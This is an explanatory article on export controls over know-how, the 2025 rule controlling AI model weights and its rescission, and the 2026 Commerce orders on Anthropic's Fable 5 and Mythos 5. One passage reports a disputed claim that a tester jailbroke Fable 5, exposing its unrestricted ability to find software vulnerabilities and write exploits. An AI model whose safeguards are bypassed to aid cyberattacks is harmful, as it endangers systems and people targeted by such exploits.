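# Export Controls on Technical Know-How and Their Extension to AI Model Weights

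## How can export law control knowledge that is never shipped?

Export controls are laws that require a government's permission before certain goods, software or technical information go to foreign countries or foreign persons. Governments use them to keep weapons, and civilian items with military uses, away from rivals. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) regulates exports of these "dual-use" civilian items under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which cover know-how as well as objects. In January 2025, BIS extended the EAR to model weights, the numbers an AI model learns in training, by adding an entry to its list of controlled items. In May 2025, it announced that it was rescinding the rule that had created the entry.

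If an engineer at an American company emails the drawings of a controlled machine to a factory abroad, the information is exported even though no goods are shipped. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* treats this kind of case as simple, with the engineer or the employer as the exporter. The engineer may also need a licence to explain the same drawings to a colleague in the same building who holds a foreign passport and has no green card, because US law treats the explanation as an export to the colleague's own country. Whether a licence is needed can therefore depend on who receives the information as well as where it is sent.

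### Why governments control know-how

The classic argument for controlling know-how comes from the Defense Science Board's *An Analysis of Export Control of U.S. Technology* (1976), usually called the Bucy report after J. Fred Bucy, the Texas Instruments executive who chaired its task force. The task force studied airframes, jet engines, instruments and solid-state devices to determine which kinds of export would help Communist countries close the gap with the United States. All four subcommittees pointed to design and manufacturing know-how, "the detail of how to do things". A buyer can use a finished product, but taking it apart rarely reveals how its makers currently design and build it. Know-how lets the buyer build the next product too, and a government can't take it back once it has been released.

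The task force ranked 17 ways of transferring technology. Turnkey factories came first and trade exhibits last. Training in high-technology areas ranked fifth, engineering documents seventh, and the sale of products without maintenance and operating data only fourteenth. By this ranking, the corridor conversation deserves at least as much attention as the email if it grows into regular teaching. The task force also said that the training of Communist countries' citizens in American laboratories needed better control.

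The ranking rested on the judgement of experienced people rather than on measurement, and the members themselves called it "obviously arbitrary". Many of them were executives from exporting companies, so the group had its own reasons to favour the resulting advice to free most product sales and guard know-how more tightly. Still, four quite different industries ranked the channels almost alike. The group wanted controls to preserve lead time. It did not think they could keep a secret for good, and it expected the lead to shrink as the knowledge spread.

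One of its complaints was that some allies in CoCom, the committee through which Western countries coordinated their Cold War controls, had laws that covered products but not data. CoCom disbanded in 1994. The Wassenaar Arrangement, established in 1996, now coordinates controls on conventional arms and dual-use items among 42 states, including Russia. Its members use the term "intangible technology transfer" for passing on controlled know-how without shipping an object, for example by email, download, teaching or conversation. The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Best Practices for Implementing Intangible Transfer of Technology Controls* (2006) recommend that national laws define when an oral or electronic transfer counts as an export, and that controls exclude public-domain information and basic scientific research. They divide technology into "technical data", such as blueprints, formulae and manuals,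 and "technical assistance", such as instruction, skills and working knowledge. A 2005 Council of the EU paper used the same term for transfers under the EU's dual-use rules. The Nuclear Suppliers Group's *Good Practices* include a document on the subject that its member governments endorsed in July 2025.

### The test under the EAR

In the United States, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gives the Commerce Department authority to control exports, the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) implement that authority, and the Commerce Control List names the restricted items, each under an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN; Cremean, 2025, *AI Export Controls*). An exporter works through a series of questions, and several key words have narrower meanings than in ordinary English.

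**Is the item subject to the EAR?** BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* covers almost everything in the United States, US-origin items anywhere in the world, and some foreign-made items that contain American components or are produced using American technology. It excludes published information and items that another agency controls exclusively. BIS has jurisdiction over any item subject to the EAR, but that alone doesn't mean that anyone needs a licence.

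BIS's *Definitions of Terms* (15 CFR 772.1) uses "item" to mean a commodity, software or technology. Software is a collection of programs, and a program is "a sequence of instructions to carry out a process" in a form that a computer can execute or that can be converted into one it can. Technology is "information necessary for" the development, production, use, operation, installation, maintenance, repair, overhaul or refurbishing of an item. It may be a formula, a spoken remark, a drawing like the engineer's, or something a visitor learns by looking. A commodity is any article, material or supply that is neither software nor technology, such as the engineer's machine.

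**Which ECCN applies?** The first digit of an ECCN gives one of ten categories, and the letter after it gives one of five groups, with D for software and E for technology. ECCN 4E091, the entry for model weights, therefore belonged to technology in the computer category. For most technology, classification depends on whether it is "required" for the development, production or use of listed items, a rule reproduced in the University of Washington's *General Technology Note*. BIS limits "required" technology to the portion "peculiarly responsible for achieving or exceeding" the controlled performance level.

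BIS illustrates the difference between "necessary" and "required" with a product X that is controlled only if it runs at 400 MHz or more. Methods A, B and C together get a manufacturer to 399 MHz, and adding D and E gets it to 400 MHz or more. Only D and E are "required" technology, even though nobody could build the faster product without A, B and C. So information must be "necessary" to count as technology at all, but only the "required" part shares the product's control. An engineer who emails only the drawings for A may have sent technology abroad that this entry does not control.

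Items that are subject to the EAR but match no entry are classified as EAR99. Cremean points out that these items can still need a licence, because separate rules restrict certain users and uses.

**Is there an export or a release?** 15 CFR 734.13 defines an export first as "an actual shipment or transmission out of the United States", which covers the email. It also counts releasing "'technology' or source code (but not object code)" to a foreign person inside the country, which is called a deemed export. The University of Nevada, Reno's *Deemed exports* explains that the rule exists because working in a laboratory is an effective way to obtain sensitive technical information.

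Under 15 CFR 734.15, a release occurs through "visual or other inspection" that reveals technology or source code to a foreign person, or through "oral or written exchanges" of either. Inspection that reveals neither is not a release. According to the University of Pittsburgh, a foreign person in the United States can operate controlled equipment without a licence but may need one to learn the technology behind it. The present definitions date from a rule by BIS (2016), and Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* quotes the agency's explanation that "merely seeing an item briefly" is not necessarily a release.

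The deemed-export rule covers source code, the version of a program that people write and read, but excludes object code, the version a computer runs. An American company can therefore give a foreign employee in its Boston office the runnable program without making a deemed export, but not the controlled source code behind it. The exclusion doesn't apply if the company sends the same object code abroad, because that is an export under the first part of the definition.

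Under BIS rules, sending or storing unclassified technology abroad is not an export if end-to-end encryption of an adequate standard protects it throughout and nobody deliberately stores it in a country under a US arms embargo. Anyone who shares the password, knowing that this will release the technology without the necessary licence, needs the same authorisation as for transferring the technology.

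**Who receives it?** A foreign person is anyone who is not a US citizen, a lawful permanent resident or a protected individual such as a refugee. The term also covers foreign governments, and companies and other bodies not incorporated or organised to do business in the United States. A deemed export is treated as an export to the person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. Whether sharing information is restricted can depend on who receives it. In an example from Just Security, sharing the same information may need no licence for a Canadian in Canada, may trigger the deemed-export rule for a South African in the United States, and may be prohibited entirely for a Russian in Russia.

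**Does an exception apply?** A licence exception is a standing, conditional permission for exports that would otherwise need an individual licence. If no exception fits, the exporter applies to BIS for a licence.

BIS can also impose a licence requirement on a single company without public rulemaking. It does this by sending an "is-informed" letter, which confidentially tells the firm that it now needs a licence for a specified kind of export, as the Harvard Law Review essay explains. For foreign-made items, only certain senior officials can give or direct the notice, and a written notice must follow an oral one within two working days. In June 2026, the Commerce Department used an is-informed letter to restrict foreign persons' use of two models from the AI company Anthropic.

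### Published work and fundamental research

Two exclusions take a great deal of knowledge out of the EAR. The first, in 15 CFR 734.7, covers unclassified technology and software that someone has made available to the public "without restrictions upon its further dissemination", for example through a library, an open conference or a website that anyone can visit. Sending a manuscript to a journal's foreign reviewers also qualifies if the author intends the work to become public on acceptance. Just Security gives the usual justification, that controlling what is already widely available would be futile and would hamper research and public debate. BIS still applies the EAR to some published encryption software and to files posted online that are ready to feed into a machine that makes a gun or its frame.

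The second exclusion, in 15 CFR 734.8, covers technology and software that arise from fundamental research and the researchers intend to publish. The research must be in science, engineering or mathematics, its results must be of a kind that scientists ordinarily publish and share broadly, and the researchers must not have accepted restrictions for proprietary or national security reasons. The exclusion still applies if a sponsor checks a draft for its own trade secrets or briefly delays publication to protect a patent.

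The exclusion covers the results of the research, but not all the information used to produce them. A professor who shows a foreign student a company's controlled drawings for an open project may still be making a deemed export. If a laboratory decides to keep a result private, that result is subject to the EAR from then on.

### Military data, and the rule in Europe

Information about weapons mostly falls under a different set of rules, the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which the State Department administers. The ITAR term is "technical data", which means information necessary for activities such as the design, development, production or operation of a defence article on the US Munitions List. (Wassenaar uses the same term for one form that any controlled technology may take.) The ITAR also have a deemed-export rule, as their definition of export (22 CFR 120.50) covers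 releasing technical data to a foreign person in the United States. An older wording, which the University of Nevada, Reno quotes, already covered disclosure to a foreign person "whether in the United States or abroad". The ITAR exclusion for "public domain" material is narrower than the EAR's exclusion for published material because it depends on listed channels such as bookshops and public libraries.

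Which of the two regimes controls a piece of information depends on the item the information is for. According to BIS, unclassified know-how "required" to make an aircraft part on the Commerce list stays under the EAR even when the part goes into a military aircraft on the State Department's Munitions List, as long as the Munitions List does not name the know-how itself.

In the EU and the UK, export controls depend more on where technology is sent than on the nationality of the person receiving it. The European Union's *Dual-use Regulation 2021/821* (2021) counts the electronic transmission of software or technology to a destination outside the EU's customs territory as an export. The UK government's *Exporting military or dual-use technology* states that British controls "are not based on nationality", except where they apply to UK persons overseas. The engineer's email would therefore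 count as an export in Manchester much as it does in Boston, but the talk with a foreign colleague down the corridor normally would not. The business guide *Export controls* lists an exception for transfers of software or technology for a weapons-of-mass-destruction purpose, which are controlled even within the UK. According to the law firm Fieldfisher, the British rules also require a licence for an employee who opens controlled files while travelling abroad, even if the employee doesn't intend to show them to anyone.

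### Where model weights might fit

Model weights are numbers that training adjusts until the model performs well. Anyone who has the weights, the model's architecture (which fixes how the numbers combine) and enough computing power can run the model. They can also remove its restrictions, retrain it or study it to build a rival.

It isn't obvious which EAR category model weights belong in. The Harvard Law Review essay concludes that giving someone access to the weights is "probably" a release of technology, and BIS took a similar view when it classified them under E, the product group for technology. But technology is information necessary for developing, producing or using an item, and weights look more like a large part of the item itself. Software is an awkward fit too, because a program is a sequence of instructions, while a file of weights is a long list of values that another program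 operates on. BIS's examples of the forms technology may take include "models", but the word was already in Wassenaar's list in 2006, between diagrams and formulae, where it plainly meant engineering models.

How weights are classified affects whether sharing them within the United States counts as an export. Suppose a foreign engineer at an American AI company copies a controlled set of weights at a desk in San Francisco. If the weights are technology, the company has probably made a deemed export and may need a licence for it. If they are closer to object code, the company hasn't exported them until the file leaves the country.

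## What did ECCN 4E091 control, and why was it removed?

BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, added ECCN 4E091 to the Commerce Control List, which classified model weights as technology. The rule also introduced much broader controls on advanced AI chips. It took effect on 13 January 2025, a week before the Biden administration left office, and gave exporters until 15 May to comply with most of it.

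### Why BIS chose the weights

BIS reasoned that the weights were the part of an AI model most worth protecting. An architecture produces meaningless output without trained weights. Developers often publish architectures and supporting code, and a rival can reverse engineer what they withhold more easily than it can train new weights. Training them takes thousands of advanced chips running for several months, and the other half of the rule restricted the supply of those chips.

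This almost reverses the Bucy report's advice to guard know-how more tightly than finished products. BIS was regulating an industry where much of the know-how was already public and the finished product was scarce.

BIS also thought that a single leak could do permanent harm. Anyone with the weights can copy them on ordinary computers and can more easily remove the safeguards that stop a chatbot from helping with nuclear, chemical, biological or cyber weapons. BIS gave the example of a terrorist organisation that obtains one copy and keeps the model's full abilities for good.

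### Which models the entry covered

ECCN 4E091 controlled the "parameters" (weights) of any AI model trained with 10^26 or more "operations" (individual arithmetic steps), unless an exclusion applied. BIS treated training computation as "a reasonable proxy" for a model's performance and left open the possibility of using a better measure later. It saw no point in a lower threshold because companies already stored weaker models around the world and foreign developers offered their own.

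The entry included a method for counting the operations used in training. For a single network layer with N weights, running one piece of training data forward takes a multiplication and an addition for each weight, or 2N operations. The backward pass, which works out how to adjust the weights, takes another 4N. Each piece of data therefore takes 6N operations, and a training set of D pieces takes 6ND. For a language model, the pieces are tokens, which are words or parts of words.

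Training a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 operations. That is about a third of the 10^26 threshold, so the entry did not cover the model. Training a model with 1 trillion parameters on 20 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10^12 × (2 × 10^13) = 1.2 × 10^26 operations, so the entry covered that model.

The formula gives only a first estimate. It assumes that a model uses every parameter for every token, but many large models use only some of them at a time, which lowers the count. All later training, including fine-tuning, also counted toward the threshold, but collecting and curating data did not. The developer of the 400-billion-parameter model could have added almost 6.4 × 10^25 operations of further training before the entry applied to the model.

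The operations used to generate training data sometimes counted towards a model's total. If a single model had produced unpublished data that accounted for more than ten per cent of the training operations, the developer had to add the operations spent producing that data. If that model's weights were also unpublished, the developer had to add the operations used to train it as well. Suppose a company uses a closed model, trained with 1.2 × 10^26 operations, to write the data for a fifth of a new model's training, which needs only 2 × 10^25 operations. The new model's total is then at least 1.4 × 10^26, so the entry covers it. Without this provision, a developer could have got round the threshold by distillation, which means training one model on the answers of another.

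ECCN 4E091 did not cover open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, regardless of their size. This was in line with the EAR's exclusion for published technology. BIS judged that the benefits of open release, including those to small firms and safety researchers, outweighed the risks for the time being. It knew of no open-weight model trained with more than 10^26 operations.

Companies often download an open model, train it further and keep the result private. The entry did not control such a model unless the extra training exceeded 2.5 × 10^25 operations or 25 per cent of a reference figure, whichever was higher. The reference figure was the number of operations that a developer using the most efficient published methods would need to match the best open-weight model. (BIS's explanation at the front of the rule gives the first threshold as 2 × 10^25, but the entry is the binding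 text.)

A closed model trained with fewer operations than the reference figure was outside the entry, even if it had passed 10^26. For example, if a developer published a model that would take 3 × 10^26 operations to match, the entry would no longer cover the 1.2 × 10^26 model above. BIS reasoned that nobody would have an incentive to divert weights weaker than those they could download. To judge whether a model fell below the figure, an exporter could use BIS guidance or technical opinions by the US AI Safety Institute and the Department of Energy, or could ask BIS to classify the model. The figure could rise as better open models appeared, but BIS specified that it should not fall as training became more efficient.

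### Who could receive the weights

BIS required a licence to export a covered model to any destination, including Canada and the United Kingdom. It would apply a presumption of denial if the recipient, or its ultimate parent company, was headquartered outside a list of favoured destinations. The list included the United States and 18 others: only ten of the EU's 27 members (Belgium, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden), plus the United Kingdom, Norway, Canada, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Australia and New Zealand.

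Companies from the listed destinations could usually receive model weights without an individual licence under License Exception AIA (Artificial Intelligence Authorization), the only exception open to weights. It covered companies that were headquartered in a listed destination and whose ultimate parent, if they had one, was too. It applied wherever they operated, except in Macau and countries under a US arms embargo, such as China. An American developer could therefore have sent its weights to a French company's data centre in Brazil without an individual licence. Sending them to a Brazilian company, or to the London subsidiary of a Chinese one, would have required a licence and faced the presumption of denial.

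The exception also depended on how the recipient stored the weights. AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, reproduces the conditions in *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)*. They had a later compliance date of 15 January 2026. The data centre needed a roving guard at all hours, or an intrusion alarm with a 15-minute response, and could have no windows in the server core. Its operator had to meet FedRAMP High, a US government security standard for cloud services, and obtain outside certification every year. Nobody who had worked for the government, military or intelligence service of an arms-embargoed country could have unescorted access.

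The weights had to be kept on machines that held no other organisation's data, behind interfaces with a capped output rate. If the full weights could leak through an interface in six months or less, users could access them only through a narrow, reviewed channel. A trillion parameters at two bytes each take up 2 terabytes, so a leak of about 130 kilobytes a second would release them all in six months.

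The licence requirement did not apply to deemed exports to "permanent regular employees" of companies headquartered in the United States or another listed destination. A foreign engineer on the permanent staff of an American AI company could thus have copied the weights in San Francisco without triggering this requirement. The exclusion did not cover visiting researchers who were not permanent regular employees, or people working for companies headquartered in unlisted destinations such as India. A separate anti-terrorism control in the same entry applied to Iran, Syria and North Korea.

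BIS also claimed authority over weights trained abroad. It relied on a foreign direct product rule, which extends the EAR to foreign-made items produced with American technology. Weights that met the entry's criteria came under the EAR if they were trained in a foreign data centre on advanced chips or servers that were themselves subject to the EAR. A French company that used such chips in Paris to train a model with 1.2 × 10^26 operations would have needed a US licence to send the weights to a Brazilian customer. It would still have needed the licence if it had then trained the model further on other chips.

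Weights could also reach foreign firms through American cloud providers. A foreign firm's American subsidiary can rent chips in Virginia and train a model without exporting anything, then send the weights to its parent. BIS therefore added a "red flag", its term for a warning sign that exporters should investigate. It applied to any provider helping to train a covered model for a customer headquartered, or ultimately owned, outside the listed destinations. The provider was supposed to ask whether the customer intended to export the weights, and then to apply for a licence or tell the customer to get one. BIS warned that if the weights were exported without a licence, the provider would have aided and abetted the violation.

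The rule put no new restrictions on using models through apps or application programming interfaces (APIs). BIS expected such access to spread the benefits of frontier models while the weights stayed in secure locations.

### The threshold after two years

BIS chose the threshold of 10^26 operations to catch what it called the next generation of models, but by late 2026 developers could reach the frontier with less compute. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (机器之心, 2026) reports a December disclosure by Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, that most of the Claude models the company released that year used fewer than 10^26 operations in a training run, and many used far fewer. These included models that had advanced the frontier. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a LessWrong post, notes that the figure includes training after pre-training. In a reply, Vladimir Nesov pointed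 out that "most" still allows the largest models, such as Mythos and Fable, to have used more.

If only a model's own training operations counted, then, 4E091 would have missed some of the models BIS most wanted to control, but the provision on generated data makes this less certain. If a Claude model was trained on enough unpublished data from another closed Claude model, Anthropic would have had to add the other model's training operations, and the total might have passed 10^26. McCandlish's figure is for a single training run, so it doesn't show whether the total passed that threshold.

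A fixed threshold also becomes outdated as developers learn to get more out of the same computation. BIS based its proxy on the finding that more computation gives better performance "given a fixed model architecture", but architectures and training methods have changed. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, attributes most of the recent growth in capabilities to algorithmic progress. Kaplan, who is Anthropic's chief science officer, still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimate that efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, a level of ability that took 10^26 operations in January 2025 would take about 1.7 × 10^25 a year later and less than 3 × 10^24 after two years.

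BIS could have lowered the threshold to keep up with this progress, but the same progress helps foreign developers. A much lower threshold would have covered models that many of them could train themselves, and BIS had justified the original threshold by pointing out that weaker models were already available from foreign sources.

### How the rule ended

The entry was in the regulations for 22 months, but BIS never enforced it. On 13 May 2025, two days before the compliance date, the Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule and planned to replace it. Under Secretary Kessler instructed enforcement officials not to enforce the rule, according to the law firm Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance*.

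A press release cannot remove a regulation from the Code of Federal Regulations, so this announcement did not repeal the rule, though some accounts treat it as the repeal. The rule had been in effect since 13 January, and 15 May was only the date by which exporters had to comply. Cassidy Levy Kent's *BIS Reverses Course on AI Diffusion Rule* (2025), for example, mistakenly describes the rule as already rescinded and as one that "was to go into effect on May 15".

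Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, for a decision on the announcement. GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), issued on 12 May 2026, concludes that the AI Diffusion Rule would remain legally in effect until Commerce completed a rulemaking to rescind it. Commerce had told GAO that the announcement only began that process. GAO also found that the blanket refusal to enforce was itself a rule, which Commerce had to submit to Congress.

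The law firm Pillsbury (2026) advised exporters to keep checking transactions against the rule, since the government has five years to bring a case. Exporters facing a case could at least have argued that they had relied on the press release.

BIS first attempted a formal rescission with a final rule that it sent to the White House budget office on 26 February 2026 and withdrew in March, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). It completed the rescission with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an interim final rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. A summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), lists ECCN 4E091 among the provisions the interim rule removed.

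Commerce's stated reasons in May 2025 concerned the whole rule rather than the weights entry. It called the policies behind the rule "ill-conceived and counterproductive" and said it wanted to keep the United States at the forefront of AI. Morrison Foerster recalls that industry and US partners and allies protested at the time over the rule's impact. Industry had reason to object to the compliance burden. *AI Diffusion Rule Out but BIS Increases Compliance Obligations for Companies*, an earlier summary by the firm, calls the conditions attached to the chip exceptions "complex and onerous". The list of favoured destinations suggests why some allies were unhappy, since it left out Poland and Portugal, both members of NATO and the EU.

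BIS gave the fullest defence of the rule when it issued it. It argued that controls aimed only at hostile countries are easy to evade, as Chinese companies had already used subsidiaries in uncontrolled places to buy restricted chips, and that weights are even easier to move. A worldwide requirement would let BIS examine risky transfers anywhere, while the exceptions, the exclusion of open weights and the freedom to use APIs would spare most ordinary business. The risk of leaks is a strong argument for strict security wherever weights are stored, because nobody can get a copied file back. It is a weaker argument for a presumption against every company from outside 19 favoured places, especially as BIS expected foreign developers to keep producing stronger models.

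### What the November 2026 rule controls

The new rule controls chips and the data centres that use them. An exporter needs a licence to send advanced chips anywhere if it knows a data centre will use them to supply significant computing power to companies that are headquartered in Macau or an arms-embargoed country, or whose ultimate owners are based there. "Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, BIS's measure of chip power. That equals 2,500 chips rated at 4,800 units each, one of the performance thresholds for controlled AI chips. Data centres that already supply this much to such companies have 90 days to obtain a licence. The requirement does not apply to commercial recommender systems, such as those of online shops and social media companies.

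BIS also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it sees a high risk of diversion. Companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States can avoid this requirement if the exporter meets reporting conditions.

The data-centre control narrows BIS's position, held since 2009, that supplying computing power through the cloud was not subject to the EAR. Until now, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), data centres could give customers remote use of chips that those customers would have needed a licence to import.

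BIS kept some pieces of the AI Diffusion Rule, including an exception for chip manufacturing and the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule for chips. It kept no entry for weights, and neither its summary nor the law firms' accounts mention a substitute. Morrison Foerster lists chips, computers and related equipment, with their associated software and technology, under the data-centre control. A Chinese company may therefore lose access to the computing power it needs to train a large model, but an American developer sending finished weights abroad no longer faces a control-list entry that names them. Unless another entry covers them, such weights are now EAR99 items, subject only to the separate rules on destinations, users and uses.

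## When does giving a foreign researcher or user access count as an export?

A Chinese doctoral student at an American university can usually help train a language model for a paper without a licence, because the fundamental research exclusion covers results the group intends to publish.

AI companies can't rely on that exclusion for results they keep private. A company that shows unpublished training methods to an Indian engineer in San Francisco makes a deemed export to India, though it needs a licence only if the EAR restrict the export of that information to India.

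Sharing controlled data with foreign students can be a crime, as the case of John Reece Roth showed. Roth, an emeritus professor at the University of Tennessee, worked on a US Air Force project to steer drones with plasma actuators, devices that use ionised gas to change the airflow over a wing. He gave a Chinese and an Iranian graduate student access to the project's technical data. He also took project material on a trip to China, despite a warning from the university's export-control officer. A jury convicted him in 2008 and the judge sentenced him to four years in prison. In 2011 a federal appeals court upheld the convictions, holding that prosecutors had to prove Roth knew his conduct was unlawful, but not that he knew the data was on the Munitions List.

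Roth's case fell under the ITAR, the rules for military items, and the data came from a military contract. It is a precedent for prosecuting a professor over work with students on campus, but it gives no guidance on whether model weights count as technology.

A deemed-export control on AI would affect a large part of the field's workforce. MacroPolo, the Paulson Institute's think tank, studied researchers with papers accepted at the AI conference NeurIPS in 2022. Of those working at US institutions, 38 per cent had earned their first degree in China and 37 per cent in the United States. These figures are only a rough guide to legal status, since some researchers who studied abroad have become permanent residents or citizens, whom the rule doesn't cover.

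### The letters to Anthropic

In a letter Anthropic received on 12 June 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered the company to obtain a licence before giving any foreign national, anywhere in the world, access to two models it had just released, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The requirement covered Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. Within hours, the company had switched both models off for everyone because it could not reliably tell which users were foreign nationals.

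Lutnick relied on two legal grounds, described in Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The first, 50 U.S.C. 4817(b)(1), part of the Export Control Reform Act, lets Commerce place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second, 15 CFR 744.22(b), lets BIS tell a company that it needs a licence for any item subject to the EAR if there is an unacceptable risk of diversion to military intelligence in certain countries, including China and Russia. He did not rely on ECCN 4E091, which was still in the regulations but which BIS was not enforcing.

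The second ground fits the order only in part. Kim's *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos'* (2026) says Reuters reported that Lutnick had cited the danger of Chinese and Russian military intelligence exploiting the models. Mayer Brown thinks the models' reported hacking abilities give that fear a factual basis, but knows of no precedent for using these grounds against every foreign person regardless of country. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) explains that BIS has usually sent is-informed letters about sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese customers. An intelligence service can open an account from any country, which arguably made a worldwide order necessary, but it could also work through an American's account, which the order did not restrict.

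The two sides disagreed about how serious the security problem was. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) summarises the government's account, given by David Sacks, the former White House AI czar. According to Sacks, a partner trusted by both sides (reportedly Amazon) had demonstrated a jailbreak of Fable 5, a way round its safeguards. He said the jailbreak made a cyber weapon operable, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. According to press reports, the method gave access to the model's unrestricted ability to find unknown software vulnerabilities and write code to exploit them.

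Anthropic replied that the tester had found a narrow jailbreak that exposed a few minor vulnerabilities. It said the government knew of them before Fable 5's release and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them too. If so, blocking one company's models would have done little to keep the ability from foreign intelligence services. Commerce published no technical evaluation that would let outsiders judge which account was right.

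On 26 June, Lutnick partly lifted the requirement. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* reports that Anthropic no longer needed a licence to give Mythos 5 to its own foreign employees, or to a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees. Lutnick wrote that appropriate safeguards were in place, but Axios found it unclear how Anthropic had dealt with the original concern. The restrictions on Fable 5 stayed, so for a few more days Anthropic's foreign engineers could work on Mythos 5 without a licence but not on Fable 5.

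Commerce withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June. In a notice reproduced by Willison (2026), Anthropic said it would begin restoring access the next day. Lutnick's announcement, quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, ended the licence requirement for both models, including for deemed exports. He attributed the decision to BIS's evaluation of the diversion risks "now presented" by the models and did not concede that Commerce had lacked the authority to impose the controls.

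### Questions from Congress

Four members of the House, two from each party, had written to Lutnick on 18 June. Their letter, published in the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), contains twelve questions. The members asked what evidence supported the finding about military intelligence, whether unrestricted models had the same abilities, and whether Commerce had given Anthropic a chance to fix the problem first. They also asked whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public-notice process that, in their reading, the emerging-technology provision requires.

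Jeffrey Kessler, the BIS Under Secretary, answered some of these points at a House hearing in July (S&P Global, 2026). He said that there had been no interagency review and that the rules did not require one. The State, Defense and Energy departments review licence applications, but they don't have to approve is-informed letters. He also denied that a phone call had prompted the order and said that the government had made its own assessment of the risk. He said that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, another part of Commerce, makes such assessments.

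Kessler's answer on procedure is adequate for the military-intelligence ground, under which BIS simply informs a company of the requirement, but less convincing for the emerging-technology ground. Section 4817 allows interim controls, such as informing a person that they need a licence, only for technology already identified through an interagency process. If neither the two models nor a category that includes them had been identified, Commerce would have had to rely on the military-intelligence ground.

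Kessler also linked the episode to a June 2026 executive order that lets developers voluntarily show the government a frontier model up to 30 days before release. He told the committee that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they don't volunteer. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* notes that OpenAI had released GPT-5.6 to a short list of government-approved partners on the day of Lutnick's second letter.

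### Is using a hosted model a release?

A person who uses a hosted model sends a prompt to the company's computers and receives an answer, but never receives the weights, architecture or source code. Rozenshtein points out that a control on the weights alone would therefore restrict some of Anthropic's employees but none of its ordinary customers. To restrict the customers, Commerce had to treat their use of the model as an export.

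For a foreign user inside the United States, that requires a release of technology or source code. For a user abroad, sending the item out of the country would also count, but the company sends only the answer. (Some lawyers argue that an answer can itself be technology. Lutnick's order named the models rather than any particular answers.)

BIS's statements mostly point against treating use as a release. In its 2016 rule, the agency wrote that "theoretical or potential access" to technology or software is not a release because it does not reveal either (quoted in Akin Gump's *Export Control Reform Offers Revisions to Key Terms*). Pillsbury's *Redefining U.S. Export Controls* explains that a foreign employee who can log in to a computer system has not necessarily received every controlled file on it. BIS was thinking of people who could open a file but had not done so. It did not discuss customers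 of a hosted model, who benefit from the weights but can't open the file that contains them.

Three advisory opinions on cloud computing are more relevant. In the first, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2009) concluded that renting out computing capacity was not subject to the EAR, because the provider did not ship or transmit any commodity, software or technology to the customer. The provider did not have to ask about customers' nationality either. After the June letter, by contrast, Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advised AI developers and their customers to consider whether they needed controls to check nationality.

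The 2009 opinion warned that a provider could still need a licence if it knew that its service would directly assist certain missile, chemical or biological weapons activities. That requirement falls under a separate rule on help given by US persons. The rule depends on what the provider knows about the customer's activities, so it would not justify a ban on all foreign users.

The 2011 opinion dealt with foreign IT administrators who maintain a cloud provider's systems and may see controlled data that customers store there. BIS decided the provider was not making a deemed export of the customers' data. The deemed export rule still applied to the provider's own controlled technology, according to the Export Compliance Training Institute's *What Happens in the Cloud Stays in the Cloud*. The opinion therefore doesn't help an AI company whose foreign engineers handle its own weights.

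The third opinion, the Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014), involved the service most like a hosted model. Customers abroad used a complete program on an American server without downloading it. BIS found "no export of software", even when the program was restricted encryption software and the customers were foreign governments. It added that there "may be export of technology in this context" but did not say what technology. Because BIS later classified weights as technology, the government could use this remark to argue that access to a hosted model is an export, but it would still have to explain how weights that stay on the server have been exported.

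An advisory opinion applies to the facts the applicant described, and an agency can change its position. Commerce might argue that a hosted frontier model differs from rented computing capacity because the provider supplies the valuable ability itself. The risk of distillation supports this argument, because if a rival can train its own model on enough answers, giving it access may eventually transfer part of what the weights can do.

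Harvard Law Review responds by comparing distillation to reconstructing source code from object code. A skilled engineer can sometimes do this with enough labor, yet the deemed-export rule excludes object code. The essay argues that the possibility of distillation should therefore not turn access to a model into a release. This is a good argument when the foreign users are in the United States, since they receive even less from a hosted model than from a copy of a program. It is weaker for users abroad, because sending them object code is an export. For them, the better argument is that the company has not sent the model anywhere.

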